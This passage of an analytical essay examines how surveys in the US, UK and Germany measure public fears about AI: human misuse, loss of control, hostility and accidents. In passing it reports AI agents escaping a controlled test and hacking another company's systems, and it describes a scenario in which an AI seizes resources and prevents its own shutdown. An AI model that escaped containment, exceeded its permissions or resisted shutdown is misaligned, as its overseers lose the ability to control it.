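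O'Donovan and colleagues also compared researchers with the public, but only the researchers answered the open question. The public's answers came from a 2023 Office for National Statistics survey that asked people in the UK to pick negative effects of AI from a list. The team gave the researchers the same list, and the top three choices in both groups were disinformation, the use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime. The public's fourth choice was worse customer service, while the researchers' was reduced social interaction.

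O'Donovan and colleagues describe this as a surprising convergence in how the two groups prioritise risks. It suggests that both worry a good deal about practical harms. But respondents could agree only on the items they were shown, and of the top three, only "cybercrime" clearly involves someone who means harm. We don't know how the British public would have answered the open question.

### Metaphors for AI

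Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, asked Americans, "What is the best metaphor for how AI works?" They recruited about 1,000 people a month on Prolific between May 2023 and August 2024, except for four months missed because of technical problems. After removing answers that seemed to be written by ChatGPT, they had 11,790 metaphors. They used software to group similar answers into 50 clusters, then merged these into 20.

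Respondents most often compared AI to a tool, such as a calculator or a Swiss Army knife (10%), followed by a brain (10%), a search engine (9%), an assistant (8%) and a robot (8%). Only 57 people, or 0.5%, compared it to a thief, and that share did not change significantly over time. They meant that AI copies writers and artists without permission, not that it has plans of its own. One added that it was "created to steal jobs", putting the blame on its makers.

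None of the 20 clusters is about an enemy, a tyrant or a monster. The robot cluster, which grew during the study, includes the Terminator but also a robot that "tries to think" and has no feelings. A few people compared AI to an animal that could turn dangerous, such as a tame wolf or a loving dog that might suddenly bite. Those answers come closest to describing a hostile agent, though a dog can bite out of fear. The researchers grouped them with answers about training a pet.

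About a tenth of the metaphors did not fit any of the clusters, and some of these may portray AI as an enemy. The question also asked how AI works, which steered people away from danger. Someone who fears a machine takeover could reasonably reply that AI works like a calculator.

Cheng and colleagues also measured how human and how warm the AI in each metaphor seemed. They measured human-likeness by having a language model estimate whether "he" or "she" would fit the sentence better than "it", and warmth by comparing the meaning of each answer with lists of warm and cold words. Human-likeness rose by 34% over the period and warmth by 41%. The warmth scores are unreliable for single answers, since "Shoddy thief" and "It grinds my gears" were both scored as warm. Averages over hundreds of answers a month should be more reliable.

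The warmer metaphors did not coincide with less concern about AI. In Pew Research Center surveys, 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in the summer of 2023, and 51% were a year later. People who compare AI to a friend or a teacher may be as worried about it as other people are, perhaps because many of the dangers they have in mind don't require AI to be unfriendly.

### What longer answers add

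Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports on interviews with 80,508 users of its chatbot Claude in 159 countries. A version of Claude conducted the interviews during one week of December 2025. It asked whether AI could develop in ways "contrary to your vision or what you value", and adapted its follow-up questions to the replies. Claude then coded the interviews, often giving several codes to one person.

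Among the chatbot users Anthropic surveyed, unreliability was the most common concern, at 26.7%, compared with 13.0% for malicious use and 6.7% for existential risk. These figures don't describe the general public, because the participants had already chosen to use a chatbot and talked about their hopes before their fears. Only 3% of the Americans who rated AI's risks as high wrote about its mistakes. Part of the gap arises because Anthropic counted an average of 2.3 concerns per person, but regular users also often run into wrong answers, and people tend to mention what they have seen for themselves.

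The follow-up questions could have drawn out what people thought would make an AI dangerous, but the published code for existential risk groups together AI that is uncontrollable, superintelligent, misaligned with humanity or a threat to human survival. The 6.7% would therefore include both a respondent who said a machine would resent its makers and one who feared it would be indifferent to them.

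*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) kept more of the reasoning by using several language models to break arguments about AI into premises, including causal claims. The speakers were guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, mostly experts and well-known figures in technology, so the results are not evidence of public opinion. But they show how much people leave unsaid even when they have hours to talk. For 76% of the conclusions, the models had to fill in at least one premise that the speaker had not stated. About a third of the causal premises were unstated.

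One of their examples is the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who argues that nobody can guarantee permanent control over a superintelligent machine. The eight premises they list for him include the claims that complex software can't be kept free of bugs for a century and that a self-modifying system can store parts of its code elsewhere. The premises refer to malevolent people but not to a malevolent machine. A survey coder would probably file a short version of this argument under "No control over AI", along with any answers about robots that hate us.

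A similar analysis of the public would need much longer answers than most surveys collect. If an answer were only a few words long, a language model would have to fill in premises the respondent hadn't stated, and it might well take them from film plots.

### Which motives the codes can separate

The table lists the codes most relevant to motive. The percentages cannot be compared across rows because the questions, respondents and counting rules all differ.

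| Source | Dangerous AI | Human ill will | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | "AI taking over" (9%), "No control over AI" (8%) | Bad purposes (11%) | AI mistakes (3%) |
| Rethink Priorities | Any mention of AI or robots (9%) | No separate code | No separate code |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | Existential risk (3.4%), alignment and control (4.0%) | Malicious use (10.6%) | Performance (4.0%) |
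| Anthropic | Existential risk (6.7%) | Malicious use (13.0%) | Unreliability (26.7%) |

Three of the four coding schemes separate misuse from the rest fairly well, but they do worse with accidents. The codes for errors mostly contain everyday failures such as invented facts, and an answer expressing fear that a glitch will start a war could be coded under either errors or dangerous AI.

None of the coding schemes has separate codes for malice, rebellion and indifference. The closest code to indifference is "alignment and control", since the usual worry about alignment is that an AI will pursue a goal that ignores human interests. But a machine that hates people is also badly aligned, so O'Donovan and colleagues would have had to put answers describing one under the same code or under existential risk.

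At most about 10% of American adults volunteered a hostile machine as their main reason for rating the risks as high, plus perhaps a few whose answers the coders marked as "other" or "unclear". That figure assumes that everyone under both control codes had malice or rebellion in mind. The true share is probably much lower, since the one published example is a complaint about slow regulation.

Researchers could learn more about the motives people attribute to dangerous AI without running a new survey. Cheng and colleagues have put the metaphors they collected online, where anyone can search for those that describe AI as an enemy or a tyrant. In the Pew survey, roughly 135 people wrote about AI taking over. A coder with access to their answers could sort them by motive in an afternoon, though most would probably be "unclear".

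## Whether people fear the machine or its users more

When Pew Research Center asked Americans who rated AI's risks as high to explain why in their own words, nearly as many wrote about AI taking over as about people using it for bad purposes. The Quinnipiac University Poll used a closed question that made US adults choose between the two. It released the national survey on 30 September 2026, after what it called "recent warnings about rogue AI agents".

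### A choice between two culprits

Respondents said whether they were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents harming humanity. An agent is an AI program that carries out a task in many steps, such as searching files, writing code and sending messages, without a person approving each step. More respondents chose humans (52%) than agents (33%). Another 2% volunteered that there would be no harm to humanity, and 12% gave no opinion.

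Quinnipiac's interviewers call random landline and mobile numbers, so a margin of error is more meaningful here than in the opt-in polls that dominate research on AI. Its March 2026 poll questioned 1,397 adults and had a margin of 3.3 points after allowing for weighting. In a poll of that size, the gap between two answers like these would have a margin of about 6 points. The gap in September was 19 points, which is very unlikely to be due to chance.

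The live interviewers may have affected the answers, though. Rethink Priorities suspects that some people feel silly writing down AI as a threat to humanity, and they may feel even sillier telling a stranger on the phone that they fear machines more than criminals. If so, the 33% is too low, but the poll can't show by how much.

In the same poll, 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival (38% very concerned and 35% somewhat), while 14% were not so concerned and 11% were not concerned at all. These last two groups make up a quarter of adults, but only 14% of adults avoided naming a culprit in the other question. At least one adult in ten therefore picked a culprit without being much concerned about human survival, so choosing a culprit does not necessarily indicate fear. These respondents may have had smaller dangers in mind, or they may just have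 answered the question they were asked.

On this question 12% gave no opinion, compared with only about 2% on human survival. Some of the 12% were probably worried equally about humans and agents and had no way to say so. But people may just find it hard to choose between two opposites. When Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more good or more harm in people's daily lives, 13% gave no opinion.

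### Why 33% doesn't measure belief in a hostile machine

The 33% chose a source of harm, which doesn't show what motive they had in mind. In the waterworks example, the former employee with a grudge belongs under humans using AI to do harm, but the other four versions, from malice to the broken sensor, could all belong under autonomous agents. Respondents who expect robots to hate us and those who expect a software bug in a power station would both have picked autonomous agents.

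The two options can also overlap. The cost-cutting system acted by itself, but the council had told it to cut costs, and some respondents would blame the council. Or a criminal might tell an agent to break into hospitals and demand ransoms, and the agent might then work alone for a month, choosing its own targets. That case fits both options, because a human is using AI to do harm and the agent is acting autonomously.

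According to Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026), OpenAI has said that its agents escaped a controlled test over the summer and hacked into another company's systems, and that neither company knew at first. A respondent who had followed the story could easily pick autonomous agents without any idea of why the agents did it.

Another reader of the same story might blame OpenAI for running the test carelessly. Neither of Quinnipiac's options fits that view well, since a careless company is not using AI to do harm. The view is probably common. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 US adults, which ended on 20 September, 73% thought AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent the technology from causing serious harm to society. People can hold that opinion whether they expect harm from criminals or from the machines, because a company could have done more to stop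 both.

The share of people who believe in malicious or rebellious machines may also be higher than 33%, because respondents were asked which danger concerned them more. Someone who is sure that AI will one day turn on us may still be more concerned about what a dictator could do with it next year, and would be counted in the 52%.

### How the same opinions produce different percentages

The CBS News poll of September 2026 asked people about the danger from AI itself without making them weigh it against misuse. CBS News reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, though this was not the poll's most widespread worry. By contrast, only a third of Quinnipiac's respondents picked autonomous agents.

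The two results can both be right. Suppose three towns have 100 residents each, and every resident rates their worry about people misusing AI and about AI acting on its own, each from 0 to 10. A pollster counts residents as worried about a danger if they rate it 6 or higher. In a forced choice, residents pick the danger they rated higher.

| Town | 60 residents' ratings | 40 residents' ratings | Worried about misuse | Worried about AI itself | Forced choice, misuse to AI |
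|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divided | Misuse 9, AI 2 | Misuse 2, AI 9 | 60% | 40% | 60–40 |
| Anxious | Misuse 9, AI 8 | Misuse 8, AI 9 | 100% | 100% | 60–40 |
| Lopsided | Misuse 9, AI 7 | Misuse 3, AI 8 | 60% | 100% | 60–40 |

The forced choice gives the same result in all three towns, although their residents have very different opinions. Everybody in the anxious town cares about AI acting on its own, while most people in the divided town don't.

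Separate ratings reveal that difference, but because everyone in the anxious town counts as worried about both dangers, the percentages don't show that most residents find misuse slightly worse. In the lopsided town, more people say they are worried about AI itself when they rate each danger separately, but more choose misuse when they must pick one, so a newspaper could accurately report either as the greater fear.

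Americans don't seem to be split between people who worry about AI acting on its own and people who worry about its users. If most adults worry that AI will act on its own, and only 33% would name that as their greater concern, then at least one adult in six worries about it without putting it first. This compares two polls with different wording, and "harm people" is a lower bar than "harm to humanity", since harm to one person would meet it. Still, the gap between a third and a majority is wide enough that the question format probably accounts for much of it.

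Quinnipiac's own figures also suggest that people can be more concerned about human misuse without thinking AI is harmless. Since 73% were concerned about human survival and 52% were more concerned about human misuse, at least 25% of adults gave both answers. This evidence is limited because the survival question doesn't specify that the AI acts alone. Someone who fears that terrorists will use AI to design a plague could have answered "very concerned" while thinking only of misuse.

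Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, says in the release that Americans are "much more worried about AI being used by people to do harm". The poll supports only the claim that more Americans are chiefly concerned about misuse, not that they are much more worried about it. A poll could split 60 to 40 even if each respondent were only one point more worried about one danger than the other on a rating scale.

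A pollster could avoid the problem by asking people to rate each danger separately and then choose between them, with "both equally" as an option. That would add two or three questions to an interview. To learn about motives, the pollster would need one more question, asking those who chose the machine why they think it would do harm.

### Whom people may have in mind as the users

Quinnipiac's question doesn't specify which humans, so respondents could have in mind anyone from a teenager making fake photos to the head of a large company. The 52% may therefore be as mixed a group as the 33%.

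Criminals are the obvious people to suspect of misusing AI, and many people have been fooled with AI themselves. In the March Quinnipiac University Poll, 28% said they had shared a video and later found out that AI had generated it. Far fewer people can have encountered an AI agent that escaped from a laboratory. Familiarity could therefore partly explain why more people fear misuse than fear AI acting on its own. However, a fake video can be harmless, and people also worry about many things they have never experienced.

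People may also fear the companies that make AI. In the September Quinnipiac University Poll, 45% of Americans had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, 29% had not much, and 24% had at least some. In an earlier poll, run with YouGov from 13 to 15 May, CBS News (2026) asked 2,064 US adults more specifically whether AI companies and developers were trying to encourage the use of AI for each of four purposes.

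| Aim of AI companies and developers | Yes (%) | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace human workers with AI | 78 | 83 | 79 | 71 |
| Give themselves more power | 78 | 83 | 77 | 75 |
| Make scientific and medical advancements | 71 | 70 | 68 | 79 |
| Make tasks easier for people to do | 68 | 65 | 62 | 76 |

Most people evidently attribute several aims to the companies at once, since at least 49% must have answered yes to both power and scientific progress. So a respondent who chose "humans" in Quinnipiac's poll may have been thinking of executives who want both to cure diseases and to gain power, and who will put people out of work, rather than of villains.

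The polls support only a limited conclusion because they were four months apart and wanting power is different from wanting to harm humanity. A respondent could think that AI companies are greedy and still be more concerned about autonomous agents, perhaps because greedy companies would release the agents too early.

The CBS question is also a useful model for asking about a machine's motives, because CBS asked about motives directly, let people choose several, and included good ones. A pollster could easily ask, "If an AI harmed people, do you think it would be trying to gain power, to hurt people, to finish a task it had been given, or nothing at all?" Public First, in its poll for Politico, also asked about the motives of AI leaders but not about those of AI. Pollsters may find it natural to ask what an executive wants and odd to ask what a program wants, even when their other questions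 describe the program as acting on its own.

### Party, age and familiarity with AI

Democrats are more worried about AI than Republicans are. In the March Quinnipiac University Poll, 49% of Democrats were very concerned about AI, compared with 42% of independents and 28% of Republicans. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found almost the same pattern in a poll for The Economist from 18 to 21 September, in which 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

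These gaps in worry could arise from fear of either the machine or its users. There are some hints that Democrats' extra worry is largely about the people in charge. In the May CBS News poll, 52% of Republicans but only 20% of Democrats expected US government policy to make sure AI is used in appropriate ways. That 32-point gap is larger than the gap in general concern.

Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans had confidence in AI to act in the public interest in late 2024. By August 2026, the figures were 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans. The technology improved for everyone, so its progress can't easily explain why the parties swapped places. The change of president in January 2025 can explain it if many people judge AI by who oversees it. If so, Democrats should be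 more likely than Republicans to choose humans in a question like Quinnipiac's. This is a guess, and it could be wrong because "confidence in AI to act in the public interest" might also make people think of the machine's own conduct.

In March, general concern varied little with age, with between 31% and 39% of each generation very concerned. The generations differed much more when Quinnipiac named a particular user. Gen Z, which the poll defines as people born from 1997 to 2008, opposed the military using AI to select targets by 69% to 24%, while people born from 1928 to 1945 supported it by 47% to 32%. Gen Z also opposed the military using AI for surveillance, by 58% to 36%, while the oldest group supported it by 48% to 29%.

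Respondents were asked whether they supported a practice, but not why, so the results don't show that young people fear the users and old people fear the machine. Someone can oppose AI that selects targets because they distrust generals or because they expect the software to mistake a school for a barracks. The results do show that people with similar levels of concern can have quite different opinions about who should have AI.

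Half of those who told Quinnipiac that they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned about it, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything. Only about 195 people claimed to know a great deal, but the 19-point gap is probably too large to be due to chance. Rutgers University similarly found that 48% of people who use AI every day are worried about it.

Fear of AI isn't just fear of the unfamiliar. It's harder to guess whether familiarity shifts blame between the machine and its users. Regular users see chatbots make mistakes, which may make an all-powerful machine seem less likely, but they also see agents do things nobody asked for. The Quinnipiac poll also relied on people's own estimates of their knowledge, and Rutgers University found that such estimates don't match what people know.

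### Whether the events of July 2026 changed the balance

Quinnipiac's September figure of 33% doesn't show whether more people came to fear the machine, as one might expect, after OpenAI's agents hacked another company in July 2026. The summary of its March poll doesn't include a result on whether humans or autonomous agents concerned people more, so it provides no earlier figure for comparison. The AI questions that CBS News published from its May poll don't provide one either, since they deal with jobs, government policy and the companies' aims.

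In March, 38% of Americans were very concerned about AI, and in September 38% were very concerned that it could threaten human survival. These figures don't form a trend or show that opinion stood still, because the March question covered every kind of worry, including jobs and homework. If anything, it is striking that as many people were very concerned about survival in September as had been very concerned about AI in general six months earlier.

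Other questions are more comparable but only track the general mood.

| Poll | Question | Before July 2026 | After July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | AI will do more harm than good in day-to-day life | 44% (April 2025), 55% (March 2026) | 53% (September) |
| Reuters/Ipsos | AI is having a negative impact on society | – | 36% (August), 39% (September) |

Opinion in Quinnipiac's polls changed a lot before the incidents, then hardly moved. The latest Reuters figure was the highest since Reuters began asking the question in March, but the 3-point rise in a month could be noise, since the September poll alone has a margin of error of 3 points.

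Overall concern could have stayed flat even if many people changed whom or what they blamed. If a tenth of the public had stopped worrying mainly about fraudsters and started worrying mainly about rogue agents, neither series would have shown it. The shift could also have gone the other way, because many people may have taken the incident as proof that AI companies can't be trusted and become more worried about the humans. The Existential Risk Observatory's surveys did record a jump in 2026 in the share of Americans who name AI as a possible cause of extinction, but they don't separate AI that acts alone from AI used by people.

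To measure a shift, pollsters need to ask the same question before and after an event, preferably of the same people. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026) reports a survey of this kind, which repeated some of its February and March 2026 questions in June and July and breaks the answers down by party, age and how often people use AI. But its summer fieldwork ended on 19 July, too early to capture much of the reaction to that month's events. If Quinnipiac repeats its September question about the choice between humans and autonomous agents, the September figures can serve as a baseline.

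## What answers look like when a question describes hostility, loss of control or accident

Quinnipiac's respondents could pick autonomous agents as their greater concern without knowing what the agents would do. Other surveys describe AI that escapes human control, regards people as a threat, or fails while running a power grid. These descriptions rule out some motives without specifying one. They are most informative when people rate several of them on the same scale in one survey, because the question format then can't explain differences in the ratings.

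### How Germans rated 71 statements

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, asked 1,100 adults in Germany about 71 short statements that began "In 10 years, AI". They recruited the sample from an online participant pool to resemble the population in age, gender, education and region. Each respondent saw a random 15 statements and rated how far they expected each to come true, how risky it was for them personally, how useful it was, and how good or bad it was overall.

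The table gives the average ratings of the statements that bear most on motive.

| In 10 years, AI … | Expected | Risky | Good overall | Useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is misused by criminals | 67.7 | 68.4 | −66.1 | −27.0 |
| makes independent decisions that affect our lives | 33.6 | 52.8 | −28.7 | −10.4 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | 18.1 | 57.2 | −45.8 | −23.8 |
| considers humans as a threat | −11.6 | 39.3 | −42.8 | −30.1 |
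| destroys humanity | −19.8 | 42.3 | −43.4 | −29.4 |
| acts according to moral concepts | −32.1 | 34.0 | −13.6 | −8.1 |

The figures in the table are average ratings, not shares of people, although Brauner and colleagues print them with percent signs. Respondents marked one of six points between two opposites, such as "will not happen" and "will happen", and the researchers scored these points as −100, −60, −20, +20, +60 and +100. A figure below zero means that the negative answers outweighed the positive ones.

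An average doesn't show how many people leaned each way. The −11.6 for AI that considers humans a threat is consistent with anywhere from 7% to 74% of people expecting it. The share would be 7% if all the doubters doubted only mildly and everyone else was certain it would happen, and 74% if the doubters were all certain it wouldn't and everyone else leaned only slightly towards expecting it. Brauner and colleagues have put their raw data online, so anyone could calculate the actual share. For misuse by criminals, the average is so high that at least 73% must have leaned towards expecting it.

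Readers can still compare the averages with one another. About 232 people rated each statement. Based on the overall spread of ratings, each expectancy average has a margin of error of roughly 9 points, and the difference between two of them has a margin of about 12. These margins are minimums because the sample was opt-in. AI that humans can no longer control scored almost 30 points higher than AI that considers humans a threat, so the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance.

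On average, the German respondents leaned towards expecting a loss of control over AI within ten years, but against expecting AI to see people as a threat. This is the best evidence in the surveys so far that people distinguish an uncontrollable AI from a hostile one. People who say they fear losing control of AI may therefore not fear a revolt.

The averages can't show whether the people who expect to lose control of AI also expect it to be hostile. Ratings of both statements by the same people would be stronger evidence, but each respondent saw only 15 statements drawn at random from 71. Only about 4% of respondents, or 46 people, would have seen both, which is too few for a useful cross-tabulation.

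"Considers humans as a threat" is also less hostile than it sounds. It describes what the AI believes about people, and the AI might respond by attacking them, hiding from them or doing nothing. The statement fits rebellion best, because a machine that wants its freedom has reason to worry about the people who can switch it off. It fits malice less well, because an AI could hate people without feeling threatened by them. The cost-cutting waterworks system could also consider the engineers a threat if they planned to spend more on chlorine.

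Only self-driving cars (68.9) scored higher for expectancy than misuse by criminals, which respondents also considered the riskiest and worst overall. American voters seem to feel similarly. In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024), US registered voters and AI experts rated the likelihood and impact of 18 scenarios. Compared with the experts, voters rated misuse, such as terrorists with AI weapons, as considerably more damaging relative to the other risks. They also rated it as more likely, though that difference was smaller and less certain.

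The German ratings of risk need more careful interpretation than those of expectancy. Respondents gave AI that "destroys humanity" an average risk of 42.3, below the 50.3 for AI that independently writes news. On an overall scale that goes down to −100, they rated destroying humanity at −43.4 and AI that "supervises our private life" lower, at −50.6, although few people can really prefer extinction to surveillance.

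Some respondents may have discounted a risk because they didn't expect the event to happen, though most don't seem to have rated risk that way, since expectancy and perceived risk were barely related across the 71 statements. Others may have clicked near the middle when a statement struck them as absurd. Half of the respondents finished the questionnaire, including its 75 ratings of AI, in under ten minutes, an average of less than eight seconds per rating. Brauner and colleagues describe the ratings as heuristic rather than thorough judgements. The low risk scores for hostile AI are therefore poor evidence that people think a hostile AI would be harmless.

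### Hostility in two British polls

Public First, which later ran Politico's poll, described a hostile AI more directly in *What does the public think about AI? UK, 2023* (Public First, 2023). It surveyed 2,003 UK adults online between 8 and 14 March 2023 and weighted the answers by age, gender, region and social grade. Asked which risks from advanced AI were important, 29% chose an AI trying to take over or destroy human civilisation, and the same share chose misinformation. More people chose unemployment (49%) and dangerous military robots (39%).

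Unlike the German ratings, these figures show the share of people who selected each risk, not how likely they thought it was. Public First notes that questions of this type tend to produce low figures, because people don't always tick everything they agree with.

The word "trying" makes this a better question about motive than most. An AI that breaks down isn't trying to do anything, so accident doesn't fit, and neither does ordinary misuse. But malice, rebellion and indifference are all still possible motives, as they are for any takeover. "Take over or destroy" also combines two outcomes, and someone might expect a takeover that doesn't destroy civilisation.

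Military robots are harder to classify because the harm could come from misuse, as when a general sends them to attack a city, or from error, as when a robot mistakes a wedding for an enemy camp. The 39% who chose military robots therefore can't be added to the 29% as further evidence of belief in hostile machines. Some may have chosen them because they thought armed humans were the real danger.

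Elsewhere in the poll, 20% thought there was a real risk that AI could cause a breakdown of human civilisation in the next fifty years. So at least 9% of adults called an AI trying to take over or destroy civilisation an important risk without saying there was a real risk of AI causing a breakdown in that time. They may have expected the attempt to fail or to come later, or some may have meant only that the outcome would be terrible if it happened. Respondents who chose a hostile AI from a list of risks were therefore not necessarily predicting one.

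AI also ranked low among dangers in general. Asked about the next fifty years, 49% of respondents were worried about AI, 83% about a major international war and 77% about climate change.

The Public First question that came closest to describing a rebellion asked people how surprised they would be if a credible source reported each of a series of events in the next five years. The most surprising event was an AI chatbot claiming to be conscious and asking its programmer to free it. By contrast, 53% said they would not be surprised by robot soldiers in active warfare.

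Many people evidently found it easier to picture machines that kill on orders than a machine that wants its freedom. That counts against the idea that British people think first of a robot revolt. But the scenario is much milder than a revolt, since the chatbot harms nobody and asks for freedom rather than seizing it. The chatbot also claims to be conscious, and people may have been surprised by that claim rather than by the request.

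Surprise is also hard to interpret. Public First points out that chatbots had reportedly already made such requests, so the answers partly reflect what people had read. A chatbot can ask for freedom because its training text included stories about robots that do. Someone who knew this would not be surprised by the request or take it as a sign of rebellion.

A newer poll included a more explicit statement of hostility. In *What does the public think about AI? UK, 2024*, Public First (2024) asked adults to imagine that people had built a superintelligent AI, far more intelligent than any human, within thirty years, and to judge how likely various consequences would be. Of these adults, 38% thought the AI would actively seek to destroy human civilisation, 27% thought it would radically speed up economic growth, and 16% thought it would put an end to war.

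"Actively seek to destroy" is the closest of these items to malice, because destruction is the AI's goal rather than a side effect. But the respondents didn't say why an AI would want to destroy civilisation. If it did so to win its freedom, the motive would be rebellion.

The figure is nine points higher than the 29% from 2023, but it doesn't show that more people came to believe in hostile AI. In 2023 people picked the important risks from a list, while in 2024 they judged each consequence separately and had to assume that a superintelligence already existed. Someone who doubts that anyone will build one could still say it would probably be destructive.

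Misuse was again the more common expectation, with 70% of respondents thinking that superintelligent AI would be used to create new weapons. The two items come from the same list, so the comparison is fairer than most, but the weapons item is still easier to satisfy. A single new missile designed by an AI would be enough, whereas the other item requires an attack on civilisation.

In the same poll, 24% of adults gave a superintelligence more than a 10% chance of causing human extinction in the next 100 years. At least 14% therefore expected a superintelligence to try to destroy civilisation but did not give it more than a 10% chance of causing extinction. Those answers are consistent if people expect humans to defeat it, or don't expect anyone to build it. Or some respondents may not have compared their two answers.

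### Trust that somebody can keep control

The Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey covers loss of control by measuring trust. The Sentience Institute, a non-profit research organisation, ran it with nationally representative samples of US adults in 2021 and 2023. The summary in *Public opinion on AI safety* reports that only 27% trusted the creators of an AI to maintain control of current and future versions.

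The other 73% did not necessarily expect to lose control of AI. Some may have had no firm view, and others may have trusted regulators or rival companies to step in. Answers about trust in creators also partly reflect opinions of the people building AI. A respondent can doubt that a careless start-up will keep control of its software without having any opinion about what the software would do if the company lost control.

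A similarly low share, 23%, trusted AI companies to put safety over profits. The two results are only four points apart, even though this question concerns the companies' intentions and the one about control concerns their ability. Many respondents may have answered both out of a general distrust of the industry. If so, the 27% reflects Americans' views of AI companies more than their views of AI.

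The AIMS researchers also asked Americans whether AI would do harm, and expectations of harm rose between 2021 and 2023, the period when ChatGPT appeared. Answers to this question reveal even less about motive than answers about loss of control, since a faulty medical program, a fraudster's chatbot and a vengeful robot are all harmful. The increase doesn't show which of these Americans had become more worried about. The same limitation applies to an item on human extinction.

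### Accidents in an older American survey

Some of the most precise question wording about accidents comes from a survey of 2,000 US adults that Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe conducted for the Center for the Governance of AI in the summer of 2018. GovAI (2019) published the results and the full questionnaire. Each respondent read about five AI policy challenges drawn at random from a list of 13. Two of the 13 describe machines that cause harm by accident.

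The researchers call one of these "value alignment". Respondents read that AI systems might, "while performing jobs they are programmed to do", unintentionally act against their users' values, for instance by physically harming someone. The other, "critical AI systems failure", is the risk that failures or accidents involving AI in the military or in infrastructure such as power grids and hospital networks could kill at least a tenth of humanity.

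For each challenge, respondents estimated the chance that it would affect large numbers of people within ten years. They also rated how important it was for companies and governments to manage it carefully, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (very). The table below compares the averages for the two items with those for three that involve people using AI, all taken from GovAI's appendix.

| Challenge | Average chance, US | Average chance, world | Importance (0–3) |
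|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | 69% | 71% | 2.56 |
| Digital manipulation | 69% | 71% | 2.53 |
| Cyber attacks | 66% | 69% | 2.59 |
| Value alignment | 60% | 64% | 2.55 |
| Critical AI systems failure | 55% | 58% | 2.47 |

In 2018, Americans thought harm from people using AI was more likely than harm from AI acting wrongly on its own, much as Germans did several years later. The survey predates ChatGPT, so the levels it recorded are mainly of historical interest. Its wording is still among the best available and could be reused with few changes.

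The five-point gap between the value alignment and failure items could reflect the size of the harm described, rather than greater fear of a misaligned machine than of a broken one. The value alignment example could be a single injury, while the failure item mentions hundreds of millions of deaths, and smaller harms are usually more likely.

That explanation doesn't cover the importance ratings, where the item about mass death also scored slightly lower. Zhang and Dafoe suspect that people considered probability when they judged importance, so that a terrible but unlikely event scored below a moderate but likely one. This seems right, and it makes importance ratings hard to use as a measure of dread.

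The average importance ratings hardly differ between challenges, with all 13 falling between 2.47 and 2.62. Ratings depended more on the respondent than on the challenge described. Among Americans older than 73, about 85% called each challenge very important, compared with 40% of those under 38. To find out whether people distinguish an accident from an attack, researchers need a scale on which respondents don't rate everything near the top.

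The probabilities look too high to take literally. If Americans believed there was a 58% chance that failing AI systems would soon kill a tenth of humanity, the subject would presumably have dominated public conversation. Many respondents probably ignored the death toll and answered the broader question of whether such failures would affect large numbers of people. The most common answer to both items was the middle one, a 40–60% chance, which people often choose when they have no idea.

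Another item in the same survey shows how much the description matters. At the start, before seeing any definition of AI, respondents rated some of 15 global risks. The questionnaire in GovAI's appendix describes one of these as the "intended or unintended consequences" of AI that cause widespread harm, which covers every motive. Respondents gave this risk an average chance of 45% within ten years, tied for the lowest of the 15.

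The same sample put the chance of AI harm of any kind at 45%, and the chance of a critical systems failure affecting large numbers of people worldwide at 58%. Part of the difference comes from the threshold. GovAI's *General attitudes toward AI* defines a global risk as one that could significantly harm at least 10% of the world's population, which is a higher threshold than "large numbers". A vivid description probably also raised the estimates.

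When YouGov asked Americans about the end of the human race without naming a cause, 43% were at least somewhat concerned. Concern was higher for several specific causes, including AI, even though each is only one way the human race could end. YouGov calls this an example of the conjunction fallacy. Questions that describe a hostile or failing AI may likewise inflate belief in what they describe.

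### Sixteen concerns, described at length

A study for the website Clearer Thinking gives some reason to doubt that longer descriptions frighten people more. Travis M., in *What's scaring people about AI?*, reports that 403 people in the United States read descriptions of 16 concerns in October 2025, in random order, and rated each from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned"). Their general level of concern, which they gave before and after, did not increase.

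People worried most about misinformation, scams and authoritarian control, all of which are cases of misuse. AI suffering came last by a clear margin and was the only concern with an average below 2 ("somewhat concerned"). The differences among the concerns ranked fourth to fifteenth were mostly too small to be sure of their order.

Three of those middling concerns are relevant here: autonomous weapons, which ranked sixth, the gradual handing over of control to AI, which ranked seventh, and superintelligence, which ranked thirteenth. The item on handing over control describes humans losing it without any escape or struggle. Companies let AI choose their adverts, people let it choose their videos, and eventually humans make few decisions themselves. A respondent could be extremely concerned about this and still regard AI as a perfectly obedient tool.

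None of the 16 items describes a machine that hates people or a system that breaks down in a hospital or power station, so the study can't show how malice or accident would have ranked.

The survey's sample is also a weak basis for generalizing about Americans. The 403 participants came from Positly, an online recruitment platform, and chose to take part. Only one of them claimed to know nothing about AI, which seems unlikely to be typical of the country. Travis M. concludes that concern is widespread across demographic groups. That may well be true, but a sample of this size would detect only fairly large differences between small groups.

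### The missing answer

No survey found so far offers indifference as a separate answer alongside malice or malfunction. Such a question may exist, perhaps among the 1,872 items in the database that Dreksler and colleagues describe, but it isn't standard.

Two items come close. Zhang and Dafoe's "value alignment" describes an AI that does harm while carrying out its programmed job, as the cost-cutting waterworks system did. However, "unintentionally" can also suggest a mistake. A respondent who pictured an accident, such as a factory robot failing to notice a worker's hand, would have given the same answer as someone who pictured a robot that noticed the hand and had no reason to care.

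The superintelligence item in the Clearer Thinking study is more explicit. In its scenario, which involves no hatred or malfunction, an inventor gives a machine the goal of making as much money as possible. The machine might take over every resource on the planet to do this, and it would stop anyone from switching it off because it couldn't make money while off.

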